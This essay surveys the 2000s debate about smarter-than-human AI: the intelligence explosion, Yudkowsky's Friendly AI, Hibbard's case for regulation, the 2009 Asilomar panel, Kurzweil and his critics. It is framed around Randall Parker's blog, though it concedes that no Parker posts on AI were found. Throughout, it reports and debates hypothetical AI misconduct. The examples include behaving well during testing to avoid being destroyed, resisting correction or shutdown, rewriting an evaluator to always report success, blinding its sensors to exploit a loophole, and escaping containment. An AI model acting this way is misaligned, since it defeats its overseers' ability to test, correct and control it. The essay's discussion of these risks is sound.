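# Randall Parker's FuturePundit warnings that artificial intelligence could endanger humanity

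## The FuturePundit blog and the early debate about smarter-than-human AI

Randall Parker wrote FuturePundit, a blog about future technology. His warnings about artificial intelligence were part of a debate about smarter-than-human AI that ran through the 2000s, mainly among futurists and programmers. Smarter-than-human AI means a machine that outperforms people across most intellectual tasks. Some participants thought such a machine could end disease. Others feared that it would displace people by taking their work, their resources or their control over events, perhaps without any hostility. Many held both views because they thought the outcome would depend on how the machine's builders designed it.

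### What FuturePundit covered

Fight Aging!, a site that promotes research into longer life, quoted FuturePundit several times. In the site's undated *FuturePundit on the Repair of Aging*, Parker agreed with Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who holds that medicine can reverse ageing. Parker expected biotechnology to make old people young again within the lifetimes of at least some people then alive, because DNA sequencers and microfluidic devices, which handle tiny volumes of fluid, were gaining power much as computers had. In a passage in Fight Aging!'s *FuturePundit on Aubrey de Grey*, Parker also complained about funding, and argued that less than 3% of the yearly budget of the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, would give tens or hundreds of millions more people a chance of becoming young again.

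Parker was more cautious about the brain. In Fight Aging!'s *Brain Aging, Common Sense*, Parker guesses that doctors will be able to grow replacements for all the internal organs in 20 or 30 years, but points out that replacing a brain would mean losing the person. Parker therefore expects brain repair to take longer, and advises readers to look after their diet in the meantime.

This sample is skewed, since a site about ageing had little reason to quote Parker on robots. But it shows that he welcomed fast technical change and reasoned from trends in computing, so any fears he had about AI did not come from a general dislike of technology.

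Another admirer in the science press, a contributor to Discover magazine, recommended the blog in *Back to the Future*, a note of a few lines. The contributor wrote that FuturePundit came years before another blog, Genetic Future, and conceded that the title is "cheesy". Neither site records which years FuturePundit ran, how large its audience was or what share of its posts concerned AI.

### The intelligence explosion and the Singularity

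The oldest idea in the debate is the "intelligence explosion", which the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) summarises the steps. People build a machine smart enough to make itself smarter. The improved machine is a better designer, so it finds and makes improvements that the earlier version missed. The cycle repeats until human intelligence is far behind. According to a commentary in The BMJ, believers expect machines to match in days the knowledge that people took centuries to gather.

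Good's steps require only that a machine can excel at designing machines, not that it be conscious or resemble a person. They leave open how fast the improvement would happen. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe two opposing pressures. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one, but the easiest improvements come first, so later ones are harder to find. The balance between these pressures determines whether the gains are limited. If each round of redesign adds half as much ability as the one before, the total gain never reaches twice the first gain, however many rounds follow, and there is no intelligence explosion. If each round adds more than the last, the total gain has no such limit.

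Yudkowsky and colleagues admit that the rate is hard to estimate, though they lean towards a fast one. One reason is that they thought powerful AI still needed new ideas in software while computers kept getting cheaper, so whoever wrote the program might already have enough hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. They also argue that human intelligence is a low bar, because humans were the first species able to build a technological civilisation and are "possibly" the dumbest that could.

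Neither argument is conclusive. The hardware argument fails if the first powerful program needs all the computing power its makers can afford, because no capacity would be left to run the copies. The observation about human beings, if correct, shows that greater-than-human intelligence is possible but gives little indication of how long it would take to reach. Still, the case does not depend on a precise speed. Yudkowsky and colleagues worried that the machine might improve faster than researchers and policy-makers could develop safety measures, which could happen over months as well as over days.

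Yudkowsky and colleagues did not claim to know when any of this would begin. They acknowledged that AI researchers had badly underestimated how hard the subject was before, most notoriously at the 1956 Dartmouth conference. But past overconfidence does not prove that AI is impossible, and by 2010 researchers had better algorithms, enormous datasets and more money than the Dartmouth group. With so much at stake, they thought it sensible to plan for the possibility that AI would arrive in the medium term.

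The event is also called the Singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term with his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity". Good had described a process, and Vinge's term emphasizes how that process affects forecasting. People cannot predict in detail what a much smarter mind will do, so their forecasts lose most of their value once such minds are shaping events. Yudkowsky and colleagues treat "Singularity" and Good's "intelligence explosion" as names for the same thing.

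Other writers, though, came to use "Singularity" for very fast technological change in general. Fight Aging!'s *Radical Life Extension and the Singularity* sides with Michael Anissimov, a futurist who objected to this. Anissimov thought that people might well live to 200 or 300 but that this had very little to do with the Singularity. The distinction is relevant to Parker because someone can expect biotechnology to defeat ageing as instruments steadily improve, yet have no opinion on whether a machine will redesign itself.

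### Friendly AI

If an intelligence explosion is possible, its outcome depends heavily on the machine's goals when it begins. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) addresses that problem at nearly book length. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. The term covers any system advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including far more advanced ones.

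This last clause rules out some obvious precautions. A designer cannot rely on the AI being too stupid to cause trouble or believing something false, since either defence would fail as the system improved. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a system by force. The remaining option is to build a machine that does not want to do harm.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI's wishes are up to its builder because, unlike human wishes, they don't come from evolution. People tend to imagine AIs as enemies who may revolt, allies who may betray them, or comrades whose affection may not last. Yudkowsky traces all these plots to social instincts that evolution left in the human mind, and one section of the work is titled "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait". A program has no ancestors who survived by guarding their status or retaliating against rivals, so there is no reason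 to expect it to feel resentment unless something in the way it was made put that there.

By the same reasoning, a program that lacks inherited spite also lacks inherited sympathy. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues dismiss the "robot rebellion" as science fiction. They find it more plausible that an AI may have other uses for the energy and materials people need to survive. A very capable AI pursuing almost any goal might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and people would die as a side effect. Such an AI might behave well while it was weak, to keep its makers from destroying it before it could achieve its goal. Good behaviour during testing would therefore be poor evidence of good motives.

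The simple claim that AIs will lack animal drives needs qualifying, because a builder who lets competition shape an AI may get something like a selfish animal. Yudkowsky and colleagues accept that if AIs developed under evolutionary pressure, that pressure would favour the ones that reproduced most, and these would use resources to copy themselves in preference to keeping people alive.

Self-modification adds a further difficulty, since an AI that can rewrite its own code might rewrite its goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues answer with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. An AI that wants people to flourish should likewise refuse any change that would stop it wanting this.

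The argument holds only if the AI correctly foresees what each change will do. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine a million successive changes to the code, none of which must be catastrophic. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. They hoped for a much stronger assurance than a low chance of disaster per change. Because a computer chip behaves almost perfectly predictably, they thought it might be possible to prove things about what a program is trying to do, even where nobody could prove that it would succeed. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Inspecting its program could not establish that it would win, but might reveal that it was searching for winning positions.

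If an AI tends to keep its goals, as the Gandhi story suggests, it would also tend to keep bad ones. An AI that began with a slightly wrong goal would resist correction for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill, so its builders would need to get the goal right at the start.

Specifying an AI's goals is hard because nobody can write down everything people value. In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed separating aims from facts. In one example, two factions on a planet, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer deaths and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller needs that shared aim but not a rule for every situation, because it can find out which side causes fewer accidents.

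Moral disagreements seldom reduce to questions of fact so neatly, and Yudkowsky recognised this when he invented the example. Fixing an AI's values to the morality of one period would also be a mistake. Yudkowsky and colleagues observe that an AI given the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggest that an AI could learn values by studying people and asking them questions, and perhaps aim to do what people would tell it to do if they knew more and had longer to think.

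Sceptics of such schemes liked to tell stories in which a machine grants a wish disastrously. In one, an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, turns the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone. Yudkowsky replied that the story shocks people only because they can all tell that the AI is behaving badly. An AI that fully understood how they make that judgement might not need crude rules. This is a fair reply to the claim that the task is impossible, but most of the task remains. An AI could understand that people would object and carry on regardless, so it must also care about the objection, and Yudkowsky wanted designers to make sure it did.

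### The Singularity Institute and the case against restriction

The Singularity Institute, a non-profit founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up this work. It published *Creating Friendly AI*, and by 2010 it described its purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Its staff did not see themselves as predicting inevitable doom. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that there would be no point in trying to intervene if the outcome were already fixed.

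The Institute was too small to do all the research it wanted, so it tried to interest others in doing it. It brought in visiting fellows and held annual conferences, the Singularity Summits. The researcher Stephen Omohundro spoke on self-improving AI at the 2007 Summit in San Francisco. His work is the main support Yudkowsky and colleagues cite for their claim about AIs and scarce resources. Besides Friendly AI, the Institute wanted research on copying human brains into software, modeling how AI might develop, and how societies make decisions about dangerous technology.

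Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, suggested a more direct remedy in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. He wanted dangerous technologies, including AI, to be regulated and restricted worldwide. The Institute's people opposed this from early on. In the contents list of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (giving a technology up), and a plus sign beside "selective support".

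By 2010 the stated objection to a ban had two parts. The first was that well-designed AI could help eradicate diseases and avert nuclear dangers, so a ban would give up benefits as large as the risks. The second was enforcement. Yudkowsky and colleagues concluded that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because those benefits, and the advantage AI would give whoever had it, would tempt countries and companies to cheat.

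The potential loss of benefits is a much stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a delay, since a cure could still come twenty years later. A delay would even serve the Institute's own purpose, given its fear that machines would improve faster than safety research. Enforcement is the more serious objection, but it is also a problem for Friendly AI. A developer willing to break a treaty to get ahead is unlikely to wait for proof that the machine's goals are stable, and a single careless project could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an AI arms race might be won by whichever competitor was most willing to give up safety for speed, and they wanted research into international cooperation to prevent such a race. Carl Shulman, a co-author of the paper, had presented work on arms control and intelligence explosions the year before.

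## Parker's warnings about AI and what he thought could be done

Searches have found no FuturePundit posts about AI and no pages that quote them. Fight Aging! quoted Parker on ageing, and the science blogger Khan pointed readers to Parker's writing on eugenics in *Futurepundit on neo-eugenics*. Parker may have written about AI often, but it is not known which dangers he described, when he expected them or whether he supported restricting research.

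Any such warning has to address whether an AI that can rewrite its own program would discard the friendliness its makers gave it, and whether governments should control AI development. Other writers argued both questions in detail, but nothing links Parker to their positions.

### Whether an AI would remove its own constraints

In the self-modification argument, programmers give an AI a goal and a rule against harming people, and the AI becomes able to edit its own program. Eventually the rule gets in the way of the goal, so the AI deletes it, and nothing then stops it from harming people. In *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008), Yudkowsky lists this argument among the three most common first reactions to Friendly AI.

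Yudkowsky answers that a decision to delete the rule would have to come from the AI's program, like all its other decisions. Being able to change its goals would not give the AI a motive to change them, which is also the point of the Gandhi story. The objection assumes a selfish AI with a conscience added to restrain it, and the selfish part of such an AI would have a reason to remove the conscience. Yudkowsky would instead build a Friendly AI whose conscience is the program that makes its decisions, with no separate self for it to restrain.

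Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, with their three built-in laws, are the familiar example of constraints attached to an AI. According to The New Atlantis, Aaron Saenz of the website Singularity Hub thought the whole hope of friendly AI was a holdover from those stories. The comparison fits Yudkowsky's own proposal less well than the design he rejects.

To explain why the objection feels natural, Yudkowsky borrows a story from a programming tutor. A student's program printed a shopping total before calculating it, so it always printed zero. The student thought the right order was obvious and that the computer should rearrange the lines. Yudkowsky argues that people who expect an AI to reject its instructions make a similar mistake, because they imagine somebody inside the machine who reads the program and decides whether to follow it. One reader objected that some programming languages do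 let the computer work out the order, but this helps Yudkowsky's case because somebody had to design those languages to do it.

The same reasoning makes the builder's job harder, because if the machine has no inner self that could rebel, it also has none to supply common sense. Deep Blue ran the code its programmers wrote, and by doing so found better chess moves than they could have written down. Designers of a Friendly AI would not have to foresee every decision, but they would have to build the system that makes the decisions. Yudkowsky thought this was much harder than people instinctively assume.

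So the reply defeats the claim that a self-modifying AI is bound to shed its values, but it does not show that those values were right to begin with, or that the AI would serve them as its makers intended. Another reader of the essay described a robot with a camera and a rule against pushing hard when it sees a human. The robot has to move a heavy object and a person is standing in the way, so it adjusts its vision software until it no longer detects the person, which lets it push hard without breaking the rule. In the reader's experience, planning programs reliably find loopholes of this kind.

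The example is contrived, as its author said, but similar things have happened. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) describes AIs that learned to play video games under a penalty for getting killed. Their designers hoped the penalty would teach them to play well, but the AIs found complicated ways to crash the game just before they lost. When Salib wrote, the AI company DeepMind kept a list of 83 such cases.

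Yudkowsky's readers also raised a more serious objection. Some part of the AI has to evaluate its choices, and the AI might learn to satisfy this evaluator without doing what the evaluator was meant to check. It could give the evaluator false reports. If it could modify itself freely, it could replace the evaluator with a line of code that always returns "true", and it could do all this without malice.

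The Gandhi story helps show when this would happen. Gandhi wants people to live, so he would also refuse a pill that made him falsely believe that nobody was dying. An AI that wanted people to live would refuse the equivalent change. But an AI whose real goal was a high score from its own judging program would accept the change, because that would serve its goal. Yudkowsky's reply therefore works only if the builders can make an AI care about people rather than its own measurements of how people are doing.

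A reader replying to the futurist blogger LaBlogga (2006), in *Planning for Friendly AI is irrelevant*, had described the task in similar terms. The reader argued that any general intelligence needs goals of some kind, and that the technical challenge is to frame them so that they stay stable by default while the AI repeatedly improves itself. On this view, designers have to make the goals stable because intelligence alone does not ensure stability.

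Yudkowsky was writing about programs whose goals someone would set deliberately. Developers now mostly train their systems, and Salib notes that this makes it extremely difficult to find out what subgoals a system has picked up. The Gandhi story also assumes that Gandhi has one settled set of values to defend, so he refuses the pill for the same reason every time. Training might not produce such values. A system that behaved well in some settings and badly in others might turn down a harmful change in one conversation and accept it in the next.

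### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

Most accounts of an intelligence explosion take it for granted that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib doubts this. An improved AI would threaten the original in the same way that smarter-than-human AI threatens people, so a sensible original would have reason to fear it. (Salib means "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, whether or not it feels anything.)

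The argument uses the same premises as the usual case for worrying about AI, and they apply whether or not a system's maker is human. A system can combine any level of ability with any goal. Staying in operation and gathering resources are useful for almost every goal. Alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its maker intended, is hard.

Salib illustrates the point with an AI that makes paper clips. It builds a more powerful AI and tells it to collect the world's steel. The new machine starts to dismantle the hardware the old one runs on, and when the old one tries to switch it off, the new one destroys it. Giving the second machine the same goal as the first would not solve the problem if the first AI gets credit only for the clips it makes itself. An exact copy of that goal would give the second AI credit only for its own clips, so the first AI would have built itself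 a stronger competitor.

The two AIs could instead share a single goal, stored in one place, so that a clip made by either counts for both. The first AI might also do without the second machine and alter its own code. Salib argues that the problem would remain even then, because a system works out its own subgoals as it learns, and two versions with the same final goal could still pursue it by very different means.

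Salib and Yudkowsky both assume that an AI will judge a proposed change by its current goals. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that he knows would make him a killer, while Salib's AI refuses a change because it cannot tell what the change would do. Salib's argument fills part of the gap in Yudkowsky's reply, since an AI that knows it might make a mistake has a reason not to risk a million small changes to its code.

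How strong the reason is depends on what the AI wants. An AI that cared only about its own output would have a strong reason to avoid being replaced. One that wanted the world to contain more paper clips would benefit from giving way to a better clip-maker with the same aim, because more clips would be made. It would still have to worry that the successor's aim might drift, but it would not value its own survival for its own sake.

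Whether an AI holds back also depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so, and to align the improved version with its own goals. The AI waits in only one of the six possible orders, when it recognises the danger first, becomes able to improve itself second, and becomes able to align the result last. In the other five, it either improves itself before it sees the danger or already knows how to avoid it.

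That count doesn't show how likely each order is, and Salib argues that the safer ones are much likelier. The main evidence is that people can already see the danger of building something smarter than themselves but have not yet solved alignment. This is a good reason to expect recognition to come before alignment, but it is weaker evidence about when self-improvement will arrive, because a program might be excellent at improving code and poor at thinking about what the improved code would do. Salib adds that some of the orders that look dangerous would be a separate reason to lower estimates of risk if they proved likely. This seems most plausible for orders in which alignment comes early, since people could presumably use the solution too.

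But they would need to use it in time. Once an AI solves alignment for itself, it knows how to pass on its own goals, including any mistakes its makers left in them. It then loses its reason for waiting, but the danger to people may be as great as before.

Competition might drive AIs to improve even if they would all prefer not to, as Salib suspects happens with people. Salib points to findings in algorithmic game theory, which uses computer science to study strategic behaviour, that suggest AIs could cooperate to avoid such races more easily than people can. But AIs that could agree not to improve could presumably also agree on other things, some of which people might not like.

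The economist Joshua Gans had earlier used formal models to reach conclusions about self-improvement, but he assumed that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower systems specialised in gathering power, and that it could not solve alignment. Salib makes neither assumption and predicts that once AIs reach roughly human ability, progress will level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". That is a large condition, because a company that wants to train a stronger model does not need the weaker one's consent. Salib accepts that people might build dangerously capable AI without help from AIs, and sees his argument as a reason for regulators to focus on other risks, such as hacking and the deliberate use of AI to make weapons.

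### Displacement without hostility

People could also fall behind machines that never turned against them. LaBlogga hoped that AIs would leave people alone, and mentioned an argument that people might not notice them. People could then keep improving their own biology and merging with simpler machines. LaBlogga expected this improvement to be exponential but thought that AI would improve even faster, at an increasing rate.

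An example with invented numbers shows how much that difference matters. Suppose human intelligence doubles every 20 years, while machine intelligence doubles in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, with the time halving at each step. After 40 years, people would be four times as intelligent as when they started, while the machines would mathematically have passed every finite level. No real process could follow that curve to the end, but people would fall far behind long before it broke down.

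The hope that such machines would leave people alone is hard to reconcile with the worry about resources that Yudkowsky and colleagues raised. A reader of *Ghosts in the Machine* was more pessimistic and asked whether people would be useful enough to justify the cost of keeping them once robots could do everything better. Someone else asked in reply where the desire to have things done better comes from. If it comes from people, their desire to go on existing also deserves some weight. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks efficiency requires people to step aside, but it would protect them from a machine only if its builders had made it care what people want.

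In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, the historian Bess argues that the danger is not knowing how such machines would behave. Bess imagines a few million highly intelligent "bush robots", an idea from the roboticist Hans Moravec, moving among people. They might be kind, indifferent or harmful. Bess grants that machines with wills of their own could achieve astonishing things and that people might feel like proud parents. But Bess would put off creating them, because many would be immensely powerful and impossible to predict or control.

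### Public control of AI

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, did not want to leave AI safety to developers. In May 2003, his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* attacked the Singularity Institute for neglecting politics (Hibbard, 2003). The Institute had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". It also thought them unnecessary, because it expected the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get Friendly AI right.

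Hibbard replied that the researchers would not choose the AIs' goals. The key ideas might well come from individuals who wanted AI to serve everyone, but wealthy organisations would read or buy their work, or hire them. A government might seize the work and forbid its publication, as Hibbard says happened with research on codes in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Companies that owned such computers would give their AIs the goal of making profits, and governments would give theirs the goal of political and military power.

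The AI does what its owner wants, and everyone else loses influence over what happens to them. This can happen even if the AI never rebels or rewrites its own code. Hibbard thought the dangerous systems would be the ones able to form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people, presumably because their owners could then sway them all at once. His remedy was a broad public movement to push elected governments to regulate AI, with an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules. He compared this to the laws that stop powerful companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting the environment.

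Two of Hibbard's more technical complaints support the political one. The Institute's guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, so the AI's owner could define them to suit itself. The Institute's full definition of friendliness also required the AI to understand most human beings well enough to separate what they all share from what is peculiar to each, which only a superintelligence could do. Until the AI became one, it would learn from whatever values its programmers picked, and they would be working for the owner.

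When someone defended the guidelines by saying they were about minds that derive their own values, Hibbard answered that values can only be derived from other values. Yudkowsky made a very similar point five years later when he wrote that there is no ghost in the machine. Both men held that an AI's first values come from whoever builds it, but they disagreed about whether the builders could be trusted to choose those values without public supervision.

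Hibbard was right about who would own the technology. By 2024, Salib referred to the chief executives of "all three major AI labs", a very small group to be choosing the goals of such systems. The case for regulation is weaker on other points. Hibbard counts governments among the organisations that would misuse AI, yet relies on them to prevent misuse. Voters may be able to restrain their own government, but they have little influence over a foreign one. Testing is also a problem, because a crash test gives a regulator lasting information about a car, whereas an AI that knows it is being tested may behave well only until the test is over.

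Hibbard's demand for rigorous definitions applies to his own proposal. A law requiring AI to protect the interests of all humans would need to define those interests. When the Institute asked him for a draft of an enforceable regulation, he wrote one. He also accused its members of contempt for ordinary people, and said the debate reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. That may have been fair to some of them, but it doesn't affect whether Congress could write a workable law.

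In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), Hibbard held to the warning while other experts were trying to reassure the public. The web page *The Reductionist Apocalypse* lists "We Need AI Transparency" among his later writings. He sent this opinion piece to the New York Times in August 2019, but the newspaper did not publish it.

When people proposed building an AI that could improve itself only a little, or one that only answered multiple-choice questions, the standard reply from the Institute's side was that somebody else would build one without the limit. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that this objection applies equally to Friendly AI, since somebody else will build an unfriendly one. The only way out would be to help the Friendly AI gain enough control over the world to prevent that. If the plan required this, the Institute's alternative to regulation was also a form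 of restriction, enforced by a machine instead of an elected government. Hibbard's question about who chooses the machine's values would then matter even more.

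## How other futurist writers judged the same danger

Hibbard and the Singularity Institute disagreed about politics, but both expected very powerful AI to arrive. In February 2009, leading AI researchers met to discuss the subject at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and most of them thought the drastic outcomes unlikely. Their conclusions are a useful check on what the futurist bloggers of Parker's period were writing. This comparison leaves Parker out because he had no known exchange about AI with the bloggers at Instapundit, The Speculist or Accelerating Future, three blogs that discussed future technology.

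### What the researchers at Asilomar concluded

In 2008, the president of the AAAI, the main professional society for AI researchers, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), describe three working groups in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. Members of the group on long-term fears read earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and mostly doubted that there would be one. They also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and suggested telling the public how unlikely this was. But they wanted more research on verifying what complex systems might do, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely it was.

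The other groups dealt with more immediate problems, such as malicious software that secretly gathers information about its victims before it acts, and who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

Horvitz and Selman gave almost no argument for the scepticism. They wanted to share the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort" but did not set them out. Their comparison with the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering came closest to an argument. Genetic engineering was moving so fast that biologists had halted some experiments, while AI had advanced gradually and rather disappointed its own researchers. Slow progress in the past is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, which is supposed to begin only once machines become good enough at designing machines.

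The panel also disagreed about timing. According to *artificial intelligence update 28* (2009), a blog post pointing to New Scientist coverage, some members thought human-level AI could take 1,000 years and others said 20. One member, the computer scientist David McAllester, thought machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes him calling this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He was more cautious about dates, and quoted with approval an estimate of between five and five hundred years by John McCarthy, one of the field's founders.

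The New York Times gave a more alarming account in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), which began with scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of control. Later in the article, the scientists discounted the idea of a highly centralised superintelligence. They worried more about jobs and about criminals who might use synthetic speech to pass as human. Horvitz told the paper that "technologists are replacing religion" and compared their ideas to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers to heaven.

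*artificial intelligence update 28* gives little weight to the longer estimates because its writer had read far more 20-year forecasts. The blog's standing description anticipates advanced molecular manufacturing (building things atom by atom) by around 2025, and "possibly the replacement of humanity" by machines a decade or two later. It presents this as a journey to chronicle and does not suggest that anyone might want to stop it.

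In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the Asilomar panel had seen no great urgency and had thought the warnings from outside the field alarmist. About five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had started to work. The case for an intelligence explosion had not changed, but ordinary progress in AI had sped up, which suggests that researchers had been unworried earlier in large part because the field was moving slowly.

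### Kurzweil's dates and Szabo's doubts

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, did more than anyone to attach dates to the Singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he argued that technologies tend to improve exponentially, and that people miss this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He gave the example of biochemists in 1990 who had spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. The job would have taken 10,000 years at a constant rate, but would end in the fourteenth year if output doubled annually. Biologists finished in 2003.

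Kurzweil then imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and thinking 1,000 times faster, and concludes that they would make a century of progress in an hour. But an hour at that speed is only about six weeks of normal thought. They would make a century of progress only if their greater intelligence also multiplied the rate of discovery by a thousand, and nobody knows that it would. Some experiments also take months, however intelligent the scientists are.

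He also chose his examples to suit the theory. The speed record for piloted jet aircraft dates from 1976. Processor clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s, though the cost of a calculation kept falling. That cost matters much more to a forecast about AI than the speed of aircraft does, so the stalled technologies are stronger evidence against Kurzweil's general law than against his expectations for AI.

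Kurzweil has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will do "everything that any human being can do", according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). He puts the Singularity at 2045, when he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In 2010 he rated his own past predictions 86 percent accurate, though some independent estimates were much lower. The shortest estimate from the Asilomar panel also leads to 2029, so that date was less eccentric than his reputation suggested.

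Glenn Reynolds, the law professor who writes Instapundit, called Kurzweil's future, in which people commonly live to 300, "plausible" and "not so far away" in a favorable review quoted in Zenpundit's *A Point of Singularity*. He was still enthusiastic in February 2026, when he recommended an essay proposing that the Singularity had already arrived. *Glenn Reynolds Jumps The Shark At Warp Speed* (2026) scorned the recommendation.

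The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far* after reading the same book. He accepted that people might build superintelligent AI within a century, but thought it less likely than his fellow enthusiasts did. He also did not think the prospect excused anyone from dealing with war, poverty or climate change in the meantime.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, objected to both the idea and the date. He found self-improvement plausible, since computers have helped people design better computers for decades, but he expected each burst of growth to level off. Computation needs matter, and even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light could reach only a volume that grows with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential growth. He also thought "Singularity" a poor name for unpredictable change, which can be gradual.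 Hardly anyone in the 1440s foresaw mass literacy, though it developed gradually.

The physical limit is real, but machines could far surpass people before reaching it. Szabo's economic argument was a stronger objection to the Singularity. Computers had taken over human abilities one at a time, starting with arithmetic, and he thought specialised machines would always beat a general intelligence in the market. He also thought programs could learn only as much about the world as their simulations captured. One leading researcher had worked for some 20 years on programs that evolve designs and had about 20 useful inventions, mostly in electronics, which is easy to simulate.

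Contrary to Szabo's expectation, companies now sell single models that write essays, computer code and mathematical proofs. Those models learned largely from human writing, without a simulated world. This removes one of his reasons for expecting no runaway growth, though it doesn't show that such growth will happen.

### Whether a machine could do the damage

Michael Anissimov shared the Singularity Institute's concern and was paid to publicise it. Danaylov (2010) reported in *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise* that Anissimov was the Institute's media director and that his blog, Accelerating Future, had received over six million visits since 2006. In January 2011 Anissimov called the Singularity the single biggest threat to humanity.

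Anissimov thought an advanced AI could copy itself onto any available computer, work without sleep and invent machines that reproduce themselves. People, meanwhile, can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, and a change of more than a few dozen degrees in surface temperature would wipe them out. Like Yudkowsky and colleagues, Anissimov expected AI to harm people as a side effect of pursuing other aims, unless somebody had done the hard work of programming human preferences into it.

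Two bloggers answered him on 21 January. In *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, Munkittrick (2011) asked how an AI without hands would remove the atmosphere. Munkittrick argued that an AI kept on a closed network would be trapped there, and that if it escaped and launched nuclear missiles, it would destroy the power supply it depended on. Munkittrick also found it preposterous that clever scientists would let their own creation trick them into releasing it, and proposed to start worrying once robots did all the work in the economy.

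These are fair questions for anyone who predicts disaster overnight, but they are weaker objections if the AI is willing to wait. An AI with internet access and some money could hire people, most of whom would not need to know what their work was for. The point about missiles also weakens Munkittrick's argument, because an AI that understood its dependence on human workers would have a reason to behave well until robots could replace them.

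The other reply came from Greg Fish, a programmer, in World of Weird Things' *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (2011). Anissimov had compared people facing AI to the earlier hominids whom modern humans eliminated. Fish pointed out that modern humans had interbred with Neanderthals as well as outcompeting them. He also complained that believers kept defining superhuman intelligence as doing what people do, only faster, when solving a puzzle in half the time doesn't make someone twice as clever.

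Fish was most scornful of Omohundro's claim, quoted by Anissimov, that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off and try to copy itself onto other machines. Fish replied that a robot's chess program runs several layers of software above the hardware and has no way to reach the power settings unless a programmer provides one. Someone would have to program the robot to resist, and Fish would fear that programmer more than the robot.

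This is true of a program whose every action a person has specified. But one of Fish's readers, Brett, suggested that a highly intelligent AI told to find every possible winning position in chess, with no limits on how it does so, might decide to take over energy and industry that people are using. The machine would work out that step without anyone programming it. It could learn about the off switch in the same way, as a fact that affects its plan.

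Anissimov asked in the comments whether AIs would never, "not in a million years", surpass humans in general. Fish refused to answer until he knew what the machine was made of and what its makers had built it to do. That was fair, but by the same reasoning, nobody who doesn't know a machine's design can promise that it will have a working off switch.

Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI himself, rejected the Institute's view that doing so without a proof of safety would very probably end in human extinction. He preferred to learn by experiment. McAllester, the panel member who feared the Singularity, liked this approach. He expected the first general AIs to be safe because they would not be very intelligent. He thought researchers could try out ways of making them friendly and have time to think about the more dangerous ones that came later.

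The plan is attractive because it is easier to study an existing machine than to prove theorems about a hypothetical one. But it works only if progress is slow enough for the experiments to finish and what researchers learn from weak systems also holds for strong ones. The second condition is harder to meet, given Yudkowsky and colleagues' warning about good behaviour during testing.

### Merging with the machines

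Kurzweil answered that humans and AI need not be on opposing sides. *The Singularity Is Near* argues that AI will grow out of human society and end up inside human bodies and brains, and that it will reflect human values because it will be part of humanity. At the Singularity Summit in October 2009, he argued that replacing the brain with mechanical parts matters little because the brain already changes and replaces itself all the time. A critic who attended for The New Atlantis (2009) found the talk rambling and much of it familiar from the book.

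The comparison works for a replacement part that does the same job as the old one. Kurzweil proposed adding a billion times as much intelligence as the person started with. Almost all the thinking would then happen in the new part, and whether its goals matched the person's would depend on its design. So merging doesn't solve the problem of Friendly AI. Kurzweil's dates also pose a problem, since they put human-level AI sixteen years before the merger, and people would have to get through those years without merging.

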